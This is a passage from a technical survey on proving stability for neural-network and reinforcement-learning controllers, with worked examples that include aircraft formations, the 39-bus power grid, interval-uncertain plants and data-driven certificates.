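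If the slope of the loop lies in $[-0.9,0.5]$, as in the small-gain example, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks by at least 10 per cent per step. A constant disturbance then moves the equilibrium but can't create a second one, and under a periodic disturbance, trajectories from all starting states converge to the same periodic response. Checking the slope condition doesn't require knowing where the equilibrium is, which helps with networks whose biases shift it.

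The loop may also have no equilibrium. In an example by Wang and colleagues, the state obeys $x^+=0.5x+b+\beta x$, where $b$ is a constant network output and $\beta$ alternates between 0.2 and 0.1. For $b=1$, the state eventually alternates between about 2.76 and 2.93. A test that measures distance from an equilibrium cannot be applied here, but the distance between two trajectories shrinks by at least 30 per cent per step.

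### An incremental certificate for an imitation network

Hashemi and colleagues certify general quadratic inequalities on pairs of inputs and outputs, of which a Lipschitz bound is one case. Putting the plant model into the inequality gives the condition

$$V(x^+-y^+)\le V(x-y)\quad\text{for all }x,y\text{ in a box},\qquad V(z)=z^\top Pz.$$

If the origin is an equilibrium, setting $y=0$ shows that any ellipse $V\le\beta$ inside the box is invariant. The same matrix inequality also shows that two trajectories in this ellipse never move further apart, as measured by $V$. For convergence, the right side needs an extra factor below 1. (The printed matrix has $PB$ in an off-diagonal block, where it should have $A^\top PB$.)

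Their example replaces a predictive controller on an unstable variant of the double integrator,

$$x_1^+=1.2(x_1+x_2)+u,\qquad x_2^+=1.2x_2+0.5u,\qquad|u|\le1,$$

with a network of two layers of 32 ReLUs, trained on 6,284 states. Bisection on the half-width of the box gives 0.669 as the largest value for which a suitable $P$ exists, and the invariant ellipse touches the sides of that box.

Slope bounds alone can't certify a bias-free ReLU controller for an unstable plant, so this network must have biases that keep some first-layer neurons on, and therefore linear, throughout the box. In a larger box more neurons can switch, and the test fails. The state limits are ±5, but no controller can recover once $x_2$ exceeds 2.5, because even full braking can't reduce it then. The certificate covers about a quarter of that range of $x_2$.

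Unlike Fabiani and Goulart's method, this one uses the predictive controller only to generate training data, so it can certify a network that stabilises the system well even if it imitates the controller badly. But it requires finding a separate Lyapunov function, whereas Fabiani and Goulart's method uses the predictive controller's, which is already fitted to the limits.

### Networks that are contracting by construction

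A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has a memory $\xi$ that it updates at every step:

$$\xi^+=A\xi+B_1w+B_2y+b_\xi,\qquad w=\sigma(D_{11}w+C_1\xi+D_{12}y+b_v),\qquad u=C_2\xi+D_{21}w+D_{22}y+b_u.$$

Here $y$ is the input, $u$ is the output, and $\sigma$ applies the activation function to every neuron. The neurons may depend on one another within a step, as in the implicit controllers described earlier. For a given network, the contraction test is the global decrease condition from the first section, applied to the difference between two trajectories instead of the state. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the same matrix inequality guarantees a unique solution for $w$.

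During training the weights are unknown too, and they multiply $P$ and $\Lambda$, so the condition is no longer convex. Revay and colleagues avoid solving it by constructing the weights from an arbitrary matrix $X$. They form $H=X^\top X+\epsilon I$, which is always positive definite, and compute the weights from the blocks of $H$ so that the contraction condition holds.

For a memory with one state and no neurons, $\xi^+=a\xi$, the recipe reduces to

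$$a=\frac{2H_{21}}{H_{11}+H_{22}}.$$

A positive definite $H$ satisfies $|H_{21}|<\sqrt{H_{11}H_{22}}\le\tfrac12(H_{11}+H_{22})$, so $a$ lies strictly between −1 and 1. Ordinary gradient descent can change $X$ without constraints, and every network it passes through is contracting. A similar construction imposes a chosen Lipschitz bound from the input sequence to the output sequence.

Revay and colleagues fitted RENs to vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter aircraft. They also searched for pairs of inputs that make the outputs differ as much as possible, which gives a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. These are the results for RENs whose neurons form no cycles:

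| Imposed Lipschitz bound | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sensitivity found | 8.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| Prediction error on test data | 30.0% | 25.7% | 20.1% | 17.2% | 16.2% |

The tight bounds are accurate to within about 14 per cent, but they greatly reduce precision. An ordinary recurrent network was typically about ten times as sensitive as a REN.

For control, Revay and colleagues start from a linear plant with a stabilising linear controller and an observer, which predicts the measurements by running a model of the plant alongside it. The REN receives the prediction error and adds its output to the controller's command. This output affects the plant and the model equally, so it cancels out of the prediction error. The REN therefore isn't part of any feedback loop, and every contracting REN keeps the system stable, even if the plant is unstable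 without control.

If the plant differs from the model, the REN's output affects the prediction error, which feeds back into the REN. For the small-gain theorem to guarantee that this loop is stable, the gain from the REN's output to the prediction error, multiplied by the REN's Lipschitz constant, must be below 1. A built-in Lipschitz bound therefore lets the engineer decide before training how much model error to tolerate.

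In a simulated example with step disturbances, the REN controller responded strongly to small disturbances and more gently to large ones, to keep the command within ±5. A linear controller has to respond in proportion, so the largest disturbance limited its response to all the others. The training enforced the command limit only on sample disturbances, so a different disturbance could push the command past ±5. If the actuator then saturates, the stability proof no longer applies. Calafiore and El Ghaoui note that guarantees for unstable plants with hard actuator limits are inherently regional.

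RENs with cycles must solve the equation for $w$ at every step, which makes them slow to train. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaces the equation with an ordinary deep network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and connects it to a linear system so that the combined system is still contracting. Training and evaluation were up to ten times faster than for RENs, with similar performance on problems that included learned feedback control.

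## Aircraft formation and a power grid: reinforcement learning under certified gradient bounds

A REN's guarantee comes from its architecture. An ordinary network can have a similar guarantee if the engineer limits how strongly each command may respond to each measurement. Jin and Lavaei test these limits once, before learning starts. If the limits pass, every policy (controller) within them keeps the loop stable, so reinforcement learning can change the weights freely as long as the policy stays within the limits. The test doesn't use the weights, so it takes no more computation for a five-layer network than for a one-layer network.

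### One term for each measurement

The limits apply to the policy's partial derivatives. For command $i$ and measurement $j$ they are

$$\underline\xi_{ij}\le\frac{\partial\pi_i}{\partial x_j}\le\overline\xi_{ij}.$$

A single Lipschitz constant says much less. Jin and Lavaei give the example

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\big(\tanh(0.5x_1)-ax_1,\ \sin x_2\big),\qquad|a|\le0.1.$$

Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the first output doesn't depend on $x_2$, and its slope in $x_1$ stays between −0.1 and 0.6. A Lipschitz constant of 1 would also allow the first output to follow $x_2$, or to fall with $x_1$ at slope −1.

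To turn the limits into quadratic constraints, start at the origin, where the policy's output is zero, and move to $x$ one coordinate at a time. Let $q_{ij}$ be the change in command $i$ while coordinate $j$ moves. By the mean value theorem, $q_{ij}$ equals $x_j$ times some value of the partial derivative, so

$$\pi_i(x)=\sum_jq_{ij},\qquad(q_{ij}-\underline\xi_{ij}x_j)(\overline\xi_{ij}x_j-q_{ij})\ge0.$$

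Each term therefore satisfies a sector bound in its own measurement and gets its own multiplier $\lambda_{ij}\ge0$. The command need not satisfy a sector bound in $x_j$, since it can be nonzero when $x_j$ is zero.

For $\pi(x)=-\tanh(x_1+x_2)$ at the point $(1,1)$, moving $x_1$ first gives $q_1=-0.762$ and $q_2=-0.202$. Moving $x_2$ first swaps the two values. Both splits satisfy the limits $[-1,0]$ and add up to the same command, and the proof needs only one of them.

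### The semidefinite program and exploration noise

During reinforcement learning, the controller adds random amounts $e$ to its commands to explore alternatives. The loop is then

$$\dot x=Ax+B(w+e),\qquad w=\pi(x)=Wq,$$

where $q$ stacks the terms $q_{ij}$ and $W$ adds them up for each command. Let $M(\lambda)$ be the matrix of the weighted sum of sector expressions. The test looks for $P\succeq0$, multipliers $\lambda_{ij}\ge0$ and a number $\gamma$ with

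$$\begin{bmatrix}A^\top P+PA+\tfrac1\gamma I&PBW&PB\\W^\top B^\top P&0&0\\B^\top P&0&-\gamma I\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}M(\lambda)&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}\prec0.$$

Multiplying from both sides by the vector $(x,q,e)$ gives $\dot V+\tfrac1\gamma|x|^2-\gamma|e|^2<0$ for $V=x^\top Px$, because the sector terms are nonnegative.

A plant with one state shows what this proves. Take $\dot x=-x+w+e$ and limit the slope of the policy to $[-2,0.5]$. With $V=x^2$, a multiplier of 0.8 and $\gamma=2$,

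$$2x(-x+w+e)+0.8(w+2x)(0.5x-w)+\tfrac12x^2-2e^2=-2\big(e-\tfrac12x\big)^2-0.8\big(w-\tfrac12x\big)^2.$$

The first term is $\dot V$ and the right side is never positive, so integrating from time 0 to $T$ gives

$$\int_0^Tx^2\,dt\le4\int_0^Te^2\,dt+2x(0)^2.$$

The gain from noise to state is therefore at most 2. No smaller bound holds, because under the policy $\pi(x)=0.5x$ constant noise $e=1$ drives the state to 2.

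Jin and Lavaei omit the initial-state term from the gain bound, which is correct only if the loop starts at the origin. They also assume that the noise has finite total energy, which fits training in which exploration dies out. Noise that continues at a constant level has infinite energy, but the inequality holds for every $T$, so it still bounds the average squared state.

They find the smallest $\gamma$ by raising it step by step, since the matrix contains both $\gamma$ and $1/\gamma$. This search is unnecessary because multiplying the whole inequality by $\gamma$ makes it linear in $\gamma P$, $\gamma\lambda$ and $\gamma^2$, so solving one semidefinite program gives the best bound for given limits. Finding the widest limits still takes a search, because the limits multiply $\lambda$.

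The same $P$ works for every policy within the limits, so learning can change the weights while the plant is running, even at every instant, and $V$ still obeys the inequality. A separate certificate for each policy would not prove this, because switching between two stable loops can produce an unstable one.

### Why the plant must be stable first

The theorem requires the plant to be stable without the policy. This is unavoidable when the limits for every term include zero, for the same reason as with the global sector. But the proof uses only the matrix inequality, which can certify an unstable plant under other limits. For example, the plant $\dot x=0.5x+u$ is unstable, but if the policy's slopes are in $[-2,-1]$, which excludes zero, $V=x^2$ and a multiplier of 1 show that $V$ decreases.

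Jin and Lavaei generally recommend first stabilising the plant with a conventional controller and including that controller in $A$. The learned policy then adds its own commands and only has to improve performance. This also avoids a problem that *MAD* (2025) describes, where a randomly initialised policy without memory makes the loop unstable and disrupts learning early on. With a stabilised plant and certified limits, learning can start from a policy that does almost nothing.

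### What the necessity theorem covers

Jin and Lavaei also prove a converse for a surrogate class, in which any operator that satisfies the sector limits may produce each term $q_{ij}$ from $x_j$. If the loop is stable for this whole class, the semidefinite program has a solution.

The converse may seem surprising, because the S-procedure generally loses something when there is more than one constraint. The difference is that the constraints here apply to whole signals, and a linear plant responds in the same way at any time. Take two signals and delay the second until the first has died away. Their mixed terms vanish, so the constraint values of the combination are a weighted average of the values for each signal. The achievable values therefore form a convex set, apart from boundary points. If the class is stable, a plane separates this set from the values that satisfy all the constraints,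 and the coefficients of the plane are the multipliers. (The theorem speaks of causal controllers, but the proof constructs an operator that needs a stretch of the signal in advance.)

The surrogate class is much larger than the set of policies a network can represent. Consider a mass on a spring with a learned force,

$$\ddot x=-x-0.2\dot x+\pi(x),$$

where the slope of $\pi$ lies in $[-3,0]$. Any fixed policy of this kind acts as a second spring. It stores energy and gives it back, while friction removes energy, so the mass comes to rest. A surrogate controller can instead apply no force while the mass moves outward and $-3x$ while it returns. Both forces respect the limits, yet the speed at the centre grows by 59 per cent with every half-swing. The semidefinite program therefore has no solution for these limits.

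That answer is right for a policy whose weights may change at any moment, because a badly timed sequence of updates could produce these forces. It is conservative for a policy that stays fixed after training. Part of the method's conservatism therefore comes from allowing the policy to learn while the plant is running.

### Four aircraft in formation

The first test has four aircraft that must settle at prescribed distances from one another. Each knows only the distances to its neighbours. With $z$ for horizontal position and $\theta$ for roll angle, each aircraft obeys

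$$\ddot z=v,\qquad\ddot\theta=\frac{\sin\theta+v}{0.1}.$$

Jin and Lavaei use an inner feedback rule from earlier work, $v=90.62\,\dot z-42.15\,\theta-13.22\,\dot\theta+u$, which stabilises each aircraft's speed and roll. This rule does not control the distances between aircraft, so they add a linear nominal controller, mainly to stabilise the whole formation. The learned policies supply further commands.

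The formation has 15 states and four commands, which makes 60 possible terms $q_{ij}$. Each outer aircraft observes one distance and each inner aircraft observes two, so only six terms can be nonzero. Jin and Lavaei set the limits of the other 54 to zero, which they call exploiting sparsity. The remaining nonlinearity, $\sin\theta-\theta$, has slopes in $[-1,0]$ for angles up to 90 degrees, and a Zames–Falb IQC describes it.

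A plain gain bound certifies Lipschitz constants up to 0.8, and accounting for sparsity raises this to 1.2. The policies' Lipschitz constants stayed below 1.2 throughout learning, so the policies met this certificate's gradient condition. Jin and Lavaei also limited partial derivatives that had been positive over recent iterations to $[-0.1l,\,l]$ instead of $[-l,\,l]$, which raised the certifiable constant $l$ to as much as 2.5.

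In a simulated manoeuvre, the learned policies reduced the cost by about 30 per cent, from 58.3 under the nominal controller to 41.0. The nominal controller's designers had chosen it for stability rather than low cost, so a well-tuned linear controller would have been a harder test.

The printed model also contains an error. It gives the nonlinear term as $\sin\theta-\theta$, but the equation of motion divides this by 0.1, so the corrected term is ten times as large. The error probably matters little, because the linear model multiplies the roll angle by −411.5 in the roll acceleration, and the corrected term changes this local slope only to −421.5 at 90 degrees.

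### The 39-bus power grid

The second test is a model of the New England power grid with 39 buses (connection points) and ten generators. After a disturbance, the controllers adjust the generators' mechanical power to bring the frequency back to its nominal value. For generator $i$,

$$m_i\ddot\theta_i+d_i\dot\theta_i=p_i-\sum_jb_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the voltage angle, $p_i$ the mechanical power, and $b_{ij}$ the strength of the line between $i$ and $j$. (The equation leaves out line resistance and sets the voltages to 1.) Each controller receives angles and frequencies from only some of the generators. As in the aircraft example, a nominal controller already stabilises the system.

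As with the pendulum, the analysis splits each sine into a linear part and a remainder. It assumes that all angle differences stay within 60 degrees, which confines the slope of the remainder to $[0,0.5]$. These are the certified constants for both examples:

| What the test uses | Four aircraft | 39-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gain bound | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Sparsity | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Sparsity and one-sided derivatives | up to 2.5 | 1.1 |

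Jin and Lavaei describe the step from 0.4 to 0.6 as a doubling, though it is a 50% increase. During learning, the partial derivatives they measured stayed within either $[-0.1,1]$ or $[-1,0.1]$. Values near 1 exceed the limit of 0.6, so the grid's certificate depends on the one-sided limits in a way that the aircraft's does not.

In one simulated disturbance, the learned controllers cut the cost from 50.8 to 23.9. Without limits on the gradients, learning first reached a slightly better reward than with them. After about iteration 500, however, the reward began to fall, until the policy lost all its earlier gains and destabilised the grid. The Lipschitz constants grew without bound over the same period. The reward stayed high when the gradients were limited.

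### Angles that may leave their range

The IQCs for the sine terms hold only while the angles stay within 90 or 60 degrees. Jin and Lavaei assume that the angles stay in this range but don't prove it, so their theorem covers a trajectory only as long as it remains in the range.

The assumption can fail even in a well-damped system. Consider one generator tied to a strong grid, in scaled units:

$$\ddot\theta=-0.1\dot\theta-\sin\theta.$$

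Suppose the generator starts at an angle of 1 rad, which is within 60 degrees, but with a speed of 2. Its energy, $\tfrac12\dot\theta^2+1-\cos\theta$, is 2.46. Damping removes at most 0.43 before the angle reaches 180 degrees, which leaves more than the 2 needed to pass that point, so the generator slips out of step with the grid.

The missing step is a containment condition like the one for the pendulum. The inequality behind the gain bound also gives

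$$V(x(T))\le V(x(0))+\gamma\int_0^T|e|^2\,dt.$$

If a level set of $V$ fits inside the permitted angles, the state can't leave it as long as the starting value of $V$ plus $\gamma$ times the noise energy stays below that level. If the slope limits in the one-state example held only for $|x|\le1$, the loop could tolerate noise with a total energy of up to 0.375 when starting from $x(0)=0.5$. The total energy of the exploration noise therefore has to be limited. Bounds that hold only in a region can't guarantee a finite gain for noise of any size.

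For the aircraft, an easier solution is to widen the slope interval used in the test. The slope of $\sin\theta-\theta$ lies in $[-2,0]$ at every angle, so a test with this interval needs no assumption about the range of $\theta$. The same step is unlikely to work for the grid, because the pull of a line between two generators weakens as their angle difference grows beyond 90 degrees.

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) has a similar gap on the same grid. Its Lyapunov function decreases while the angles of connected generators are within 90 degrees of each other, and Cui, Jiang and Zhang conclude that every such state belongs to the region of attraction, whatever its frequency. The generator above is a counterexample if part of its damping comes from the controller. The decrease proves convergence only for states in level sets that fit inside the 90-degree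 range.

Later work enforces the containment during learning. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) starts from a region $\Omega$ with a known Lyapunov function $V$. At every state in $\Omega$, each policy must give a command within the actuator limits, keep the next state in $\Omega$, and reduce $V$ by a set margin. Trajectories that start in $\Omega$ then stay there, and every policy produced during learning is stabilising. But the proof needs these conditions to hold at all states in $\Omega$, and satisfying them at sampled states isn't enough by itself.

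### Enforcing the limits

One-sided limits that an engineer reads off during training describe the derivatives only at the states the system visited, under the weights it had at the time. The theorem requires the limits to hold at every state in the region and for every later policy. If the engineer revises the limits during training, $P$ changes too, and the argument that one Lyapunov function covers all weight changes no longer applies.

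Jin and Lavaei enforce a limit on the network's overall Lipschitz constant. Two penalties encourage smooth policies, and a hard threshold shrinks the weights whenever the constant exceeds the limit. For a five-layer network with a constant of 2 and a limit of 1.2, the threshold multiplies every layer's weights by $0.6^{1/5}\approx0.90$. But the threshold doesn't constrain the sign of the slope. In the one-state example, the certified interval is $[-2,0.5]$, and a cap of 2 on the Lipschitz constant would let the slope reach +2, where the loop is unstable.

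An architecture from outside control theory closes this gap. In *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) design classifiers whose output never falls when certain inputs rise, one of which selects particle collisions for an experiment at CERN. They build a network $g$ whose partial derivatives all lie in $[-\lambda,\lambda]$ and add $\lambda x_j$ for each chosen input $x_j$, so the sum's derivatives with respect to those inputs lie in $[0,2\lambda]$ everywhere.

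Rescaling the inputs and changing the linear term gives any interval. For the grid's limits of $[-1.1,0.11]$, a controller with one measurement would be

$$\pi(x)=-0.495\,x+g(0.605\,x)-g(0),\qquad|g'|\le1.$$

Every choice of weights for $g$ then satisfies the certificate, and the last term makes the output zero at the origin. To bound $g$, Nolte and colleagues limit the largest absolute column sum of each weight matrix. They also replace ReLU with an activation function that sorts its inputs in small groups, because ReLU networks under such limits can't represent even $|x|$ at the full permitted slope.

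The way a policy network enforces its Lipschitz bound also affects how well it learns. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared several ways to enforce the bound. Spectral normalisation, the most common, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. On the video game Pong, it never produced a winning policy for bounds of 20 or less. "Sandwich" layers, which derive from the same kind of quadratic constraints as LipSDP, did much better.

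In the pendulum swing-up task, a policy built from Sandwich layers with a Lipschitz bound of 4 earned almost the same reward as an unbounded policy (−157 against −153). The bounded policy kept the pendulum upright despite a delay of 0.1 seconds, while the unbounded one failed. A bound of 3 was too tight and hurt performance. These results come only from simulation, because a Lipschitz bound on the policy is not enough by itself to prove anything about the closed loop.

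### Monotone controllers for the grid

Cui and colleagues do not need to limit how steep their controllers are. Each controller takes only the frequency deviation at its own bus as input, and its output must increase with that deviation and be zero when the deviation is zero. The controller therefore always opposes the deviation, like friction, and removes energy however steep it is.

They enforce this through the weights. For positive deviations $\omega$, the controller is a sum of ReLUs that switch on one after another as $\omega$ grows:

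$$f(\omega)=\sum_lq_l\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\omega-d_l),\qquad0=d_1\le d_2\le\dots$$

Once the first $l$ ReLUs are active, the slope is $q_1+\dots+q_l$. The training algorithm adjusts these partial sums directly and keeps them nonnegative, so the function never decreases. A mirrored copy handles negative deviations.

The proof is for continuous time, and a sampled controller again needs a limit on its slope. If a controller with slope $k$ acts on an inertia $m$ every $h$ seconds and nothing else affects the frequency, each step multiplies the frequency deviation by $1-kh/m$. The deviation therefore grows in magnitude once $k$ exceeds $2m/h$.

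*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) extends the monotone design to controllers that return the frequency to its nominal value by acting on an integral variable. When controllers share measurements, as in Jin and Lavaei's grid, it is natural to impose monotonicity on them jointly. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) requires the group of controllers to be monotone as a whole, which is less restrictive than requiring it of each controller, and obtains global asymptotic stability for voltage control.

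### Certifying a class or a single policy

A certificate for a whole class of controllers has to hold for the worst one, which may be far worse than any that learning produces. Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020) tried both approaches in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*. Their first method normalises all weight matrices during learning so that the small-gain theorem always applies. It requires a plant with a finite gain, which rules out the inverted pendulum, and it limits the weights so strictly that control performance suffers.

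The second method normalises the weights more loosely and, once learning has finished, runs the local sector test of Yin and colleagues on the network. Smaller weights keep the neurons in the nearly linear part of their activation curves, so the sectors are tighter and the test succeeds more often. But the method gives no guarantee during learning.

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) likewise certifies one finished policy, using additional networks to help form the Lyapunov function. Other methods learn the certificate together with the policy. *ContractionPPO* (2026) does this for a walking robot, where the certificate is a measure of distance in which trajectories should converge. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks with preset Lipschitz constants for both the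 controller and the Lyapunov function, which makes verifying the pair over a bounded set of states much faster.

*React to Surprises* (2025) also covers whole classes of controllers, but larger ones. Its Youla-REN extends the stable-by-design use of RENs to partially observed nonlinear plants, so stability doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, the reward or the data. For microgrids, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues instead impose a Lyapunov condition on the network's weights during training (*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, 2026).

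All these guarantees need some model of the plant. Without one, a low training cost can be misleading evidence of stability. When Cui and colleagues trained a controller for the 39-bus grid without the monotonicity requirement, its training loss converged, yet the deployed controller caused large oscillations. Each training run had covered only two seconds. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) likewise warns against judging stability from the accumulated cost. It uses a finite number of recorded trajectories to derive a lower bound on the probability that the loop is stable, and the bound rises with both the number and length of the trajectories.

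## Plants known only through intervals or recorded data

An engineer may know only a range for each entry of the plant's matrices, or have only a short recording of the plant's behaviour. In both cases, one certificate has to cover every plant that fits that information. The engineer still knows the controller exactly, because the network's weights can be read directly.

### Intervals for the matrix entries

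Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, give every entry of $A$ and $B$ a lower and an upper limit. They assume the network outputs zero at the origin, so the origin is an equilibrium for every plant in the set.

The decrease condition from the pendulum section contains products such as $A^\top PA$, which are quadratic in the plant. Let $G=[A+BN_{ux}\;\;BN_{uw}]$ be the matrix that maps the state and the neuron outputs to the next state, and let $S(\Lambda)$ be the sector term. By the Schur complement, the condition is equivalent to

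$$\begin{bmatrix}S(\Lambda)-\mathrm{diag}(P,0)&G^\top P\\PG&-P\end{bmatrix}\prec0.$$

For fixed $P$ and $\Lambda$, this matrix depends linearly on $A$ and $B$. Every plant in the set is a weighted average of the corner plants, which have every entry at one of its two limits. A weighted average of negative definite matrices is negative definite, so if one $P$ and one $\Lambda$ satisfy the inequality at all corners, they satisfy it for the whole set. The containment conditions don't involve the plant, so they stay the same. The ellipsoid $x^\top Px\le1$ then lies in the robust region of attraction, and minimising the trace of $P$ again enlarges it.

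For the loop $x(k+1)=a\,x(k)-\tanh(x(k))$ with $a$ known only to lie between 1.15 and 1.25, the largest value, $a=1.25$, determines the certified interval. The interval ends where $\tanh(x)=0.25x$, at about 4.0. If the engineer knew that $a=1.2$, it would end at 5.0.

As with Jin and Lavaei's policies, a shared $P$ also covers a plant that changes from step to step, for example as a part wears, but it makes the test stricter than necessary for a fixed plant.

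### How many corners to check

With $n$ states and $m$ commands there are up to $2^{n(n+m)}$ corners. A pendulum has at most 64, but a plant with five states and two commands can have $2^{35}$, about 34 billion.

Checking a subset of the corners is enough. For a given pair of vectors $y$ and $z$, errors $\delta_{ij}$ in the matrix entries change the quadratic form by $2\sum_{i,j}y_i\delta_{ij}z_j$. This change is largest when each $\delta_{ij}$ is at its limit with the same sign as $y_iz_j$, so the worst corner always has a sign pattern made of one sign per row times one sign per column. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2008) use this in *A new vertex result for robustness problems with interval matrix uncertainty* to reduce the number of corners to $2^{2n+m}$, with the same result as checking them all. In the example with five states and two commands, 4,096 corners are enough. The number still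 grows exponentially, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

Zhang and Xu avoid corners altogether by bounding the effect of each error separately. If $|\delta|\le r$, then for any $\gamma>0$

$$2y\,\delta\,z\le\gamma r^2z^2+\frac{y^2}{\gamma}.$$

Adding these bounds gives one larger LMI in which the solver also chooses the weights $\gamma$. Zhang and Xu extend three such LMIs from earlier work on linear systems and prove that if one has a solution, all three do. An engineer can therefore use the one that takes the least computation without shrinking the certified region.

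### A pendulum of uncertain length and a chain of carts

The first example uses the pendulum network of Yin and colleagues and a pendulum length between 0.49 and 0.51 m. The corner test certifies an area of 1.561 in 3.0 seconds, and the three relaxed tests each certify 1.560 in 0.5 to 4.3 seconds. Zhang and Xu list a friction coefficient of 0.05, a tenth of the value in the earlier pendulum section, so these areas don't apply to the pendulum in that section.

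The intervals also include plants that no single pendulum length could produce. Shortening a pendulum increases both its gravity term and its response to the motor, but the intervals allow the gravity term of a 49 cm pendulum to be combined with the motor response of a 51 cm one. Relative to the motor response, gravity is then as strong as for a 53 cm pendulum, so the certificate has to cover a length error of 3 cm although the real error is at most 1 cm.

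The model also replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$. The certified plant may change at every step, so an engineer could also cover this error by reducing the lower bound of the gravity interval by 9 per cent and adding the earlier containment condition for angles up to 0.73 rad.

In the second example, springs and dampers connect one to four carts, with 5 per cent uncertainty in every stiffness and damping coefficient:

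| Carts | States | Fastest relaxed test (s) | Corner test (s) | Volume, relaxed | Volume, corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.098 | 0.103 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.142 | 2.153 | 288.2 | 288.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.169 | 673.4 | 2,036 | 2,051 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.320 | over 3 hours | 22,473 | – |

For three carts, the relaxed test is about 4,000 times faster than the corner test and loses less than 1 per cent of the volume. The corner test also benefits from the structure of the chain, which must leave most entries exact. If all entries were uncertain, three carts would have $2^{54}$ corners, too many to check in 673 seconds.

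### A recording in place of a model

Zhang, Coulson and Xu (2026), in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, assume only that the plant is linear. They record $T$ steps and collect the states, commands and next states in the columns of

$$X_-=[x(0)\,\dots\,x(T-1)],\quad U_-=[u(0)\,\dots\,u(T-1)],\quad X_+=[x(1)\,\dots\,x(T)].$$

Without noise, $X_+=AX_-+BU_-$. Suppose that $T=n+m$ and that the matrix formed by stacking $X_-$ on $U_-$ has full rank. Any state $x$ and command $u$ are then a weighted sum of the recorded pairs, with weights $\eta$ that satisfy $X_-\eta=x$ and $U_-\eta=u$. Since the plant is linear, the next state is the same weighted sum of the recorded next states, $X_+\eta$. The change in the Lyapunov function is

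$$V(x^+)-V(x)=\eta^\top\big(X_+^\top PX_+-X_-^\top PX_-\big)\eta.$$

Neither $A$ nor $B$ appears. The sector terms can also be written using $\eta$ and the hidden neurons' outputs, which gives an LMI of the same size as the model-based one. The two LMIs differ only by an invertible change of variables, so they have the same solutions and certify the same region.

In the noiseless case the method saves little work, because one matrix inversion recovers $A$ and $B$ from the same data. Zhang and colleagues use this case mainly as a basis for the noisy one.

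### What makes a recording rich enough

The rank condition requires the commands to vary independently of the states. A linear controller $u=Kx$ would violate this condition, and no amount of closed-loop data would separate the effect of $A$ from that of $B$. A neural controller avoids this problem only because it is nonlinear, and it is nearly linear close to the equilibrium.

In the example plant $x(k+1)=a\,x(k)+b\,u(k)$, the coefficients $a$ and $b$ are unknown, and their true values are 1.2 and 1. Under the controller $u=-\tanh(x)$, the state goes from 1 to 0.438 and then to 0.114. Predicting the next state from $x=3$ requires combining these two recorded steps with weights of about 10.2 and −16.4. This gives the correct value, 2.605, but an error of 0.01 in each recorded next state could change the prediction by 0.27.

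Separate experiments make the prediction much less sensitive to errors. If the engineer records one step from $x=1$ with no command and one from $x=0$ with a command of 1, the weights are 3 and −0.995, and the same errors change the prediction by at most 0.04.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that closed-loop data may not be rich enough and leave weaker data conditions to future work. For example, the pendulum network's first layer is almost exactly linear in the region that Yin and colleagues certified, so data recorded there may carry little information about $B$ unless the second layer or the torque limit adds curvature.

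### A noisy recording of a scalar loop

With noise, several plants can explain the same recording. Suppose the engineer knows that $b=1$ and records

$$x(k+1)=a\,x(k)+u(k)+e(k),\qquad u=-\tanh(x),\qquad|e(k)|\le0.05.$$

The true value of $a$ is again 1.2. Each step restricts $a$ to an interval with centre $(x(k+1)-u(k))/x(k)$ and half-width $0.05/|x(k)|$:

| $x(k)$ | $u(k)$ | $x(k+1)$ | Values of $a$ consistent with this step |
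|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.762 | 0.47 | 1.182 to 1.282 |
| 0.47 | −0.438 | 0.09 | 1.017 to 1.230 |
| 0.09 | −0.090 | 0.05 | 0.997 to 2.108 |

Only values between 1.182 and 1.230 are consistent with all three steps. *Learning controllers for performance through LMI regions* (2021) gives the general version, in which the set of possible plants is the intersection of the sets that the individual data points allow.

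The upper end of the interval, $a=1.230$, limits the certificate. At that value the region of attraction ends at about 4.34, so no method can certify more from this recording, although the true region extends to 5.0. With the first step alone, the limit would have been 3.5. The third step adds nothing because the state is already so small that the noise hides the effect of $a$. Recordings made under a stabilising controller therefore become less informative as the state converges.

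The certified limit also depends on the form of the noise bound. Many data-driven methods bound the total energy of the noise instead of each sample. The bound of 0.05 on each sample then becomes $\sum e(k)^2\le0.0025\,T$, which also allows an error above 0.05 if the others are small enough. Under this bound, the first two steps restrict $a$ to between 1.163 and 1.261, and the limit falls to 3.83. Including the third step widens the interval to between 1.154 and 1.275 and lowers the limit to 3.64, because that step raises the total noise allowed but adds almost no information about $a$. *Controller synthesis for input-state data with measurement errors* (2024) likewise found in its numerical examples that energy bounds derived from bounds on single samples should be used with caution.

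### The noisy condition and the pendulum

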